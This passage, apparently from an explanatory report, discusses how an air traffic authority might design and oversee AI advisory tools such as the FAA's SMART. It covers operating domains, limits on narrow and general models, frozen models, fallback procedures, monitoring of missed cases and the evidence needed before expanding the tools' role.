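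Separation limits the damage from a bad recommendation, since SMART can't send two aircraft towards each other. But its recommendations can still affect safety. A reroute around a storm puts more aircraft into another sector, whose controller has to keep them apart. Separation also isn't evidence that the tool saves time, which is the reason for buying it.

### Choices for the designer

Suppose an air traffic authority wanted to go further than SMART and use a fixed program for routine separation and a general model to advise on unusual cases. It would have to settle several questions before the program handled any traffic.

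The operating domain should consist of conditions that software can measure, rather than a vague category like "normal traffic". It might cover fixed routes above a certain height, up to 40 aircraft, with every transponder and radio working. SMART's planned first domain was airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Flying Magazine's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. A simple separate program should check the limits and treat missing data as a reason to escalate.

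Both models need limits on what they can do. The narrow model might issue only instructions from a fixed list. The general model could propose anything, including a low pass to inspect an aircraft's wheels, but only to an air traffic controller. If it could radio its proposals directly to pilots, the two models together would act as a general system.

Both models should stay frozen while in use, and the draft certification standard allows only frozen models. Engineers can collect the difficult cases, retrain a copy and test it before release. An authority that rents its general model also needs a contract that forbids the provider from changing it without notice. When either model changes, engineers should test the two together again, because a new general model may respond differently to the same escalated case.

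The fallback has to keep aircraft safe until the general model or the controller produces a solution. For two aircraft in conflict, that might mean holding them at levels 1,000 feet apart. The fallback should use different data links and software from the main system. It also needs enough staff for the worst hour, and those staff need regular practice because their skills will fade without it.

Misses are hard to monitor because a record of escalations doesn't include them. If one case in 100,000 is a miss, a reviewer who examined 10,000 random cases would probably find none. Engineers can learn more by running known unusual cases through a simulator that uses the same software, and by examining every event in which a controller had to intervene or another alarm went off. They should also record how often people reject the advice, because a drop to zero could mean either that the advice has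 become perfect or that people have stopped checking it.

Finally, before the trial begins, the authority should decide and publish what evidence would justify expansion. In May, Bedford said that three companies' simulations represented the airspace at "about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). Unless the 96% is defined, outsiders cannot tell whether it is good enough. To test a planning tool, the authority could withhold a random half of the recommendations and compare the delays. To test a program for separating aircraft, it would need simulated emergencies, a long period in which the program's instructions were only logged, and a count of the unusual cases the program failed to recognise. The authority should require new evidence before it lets the program send instructions to aircraft, even if the program has given good advice for years.
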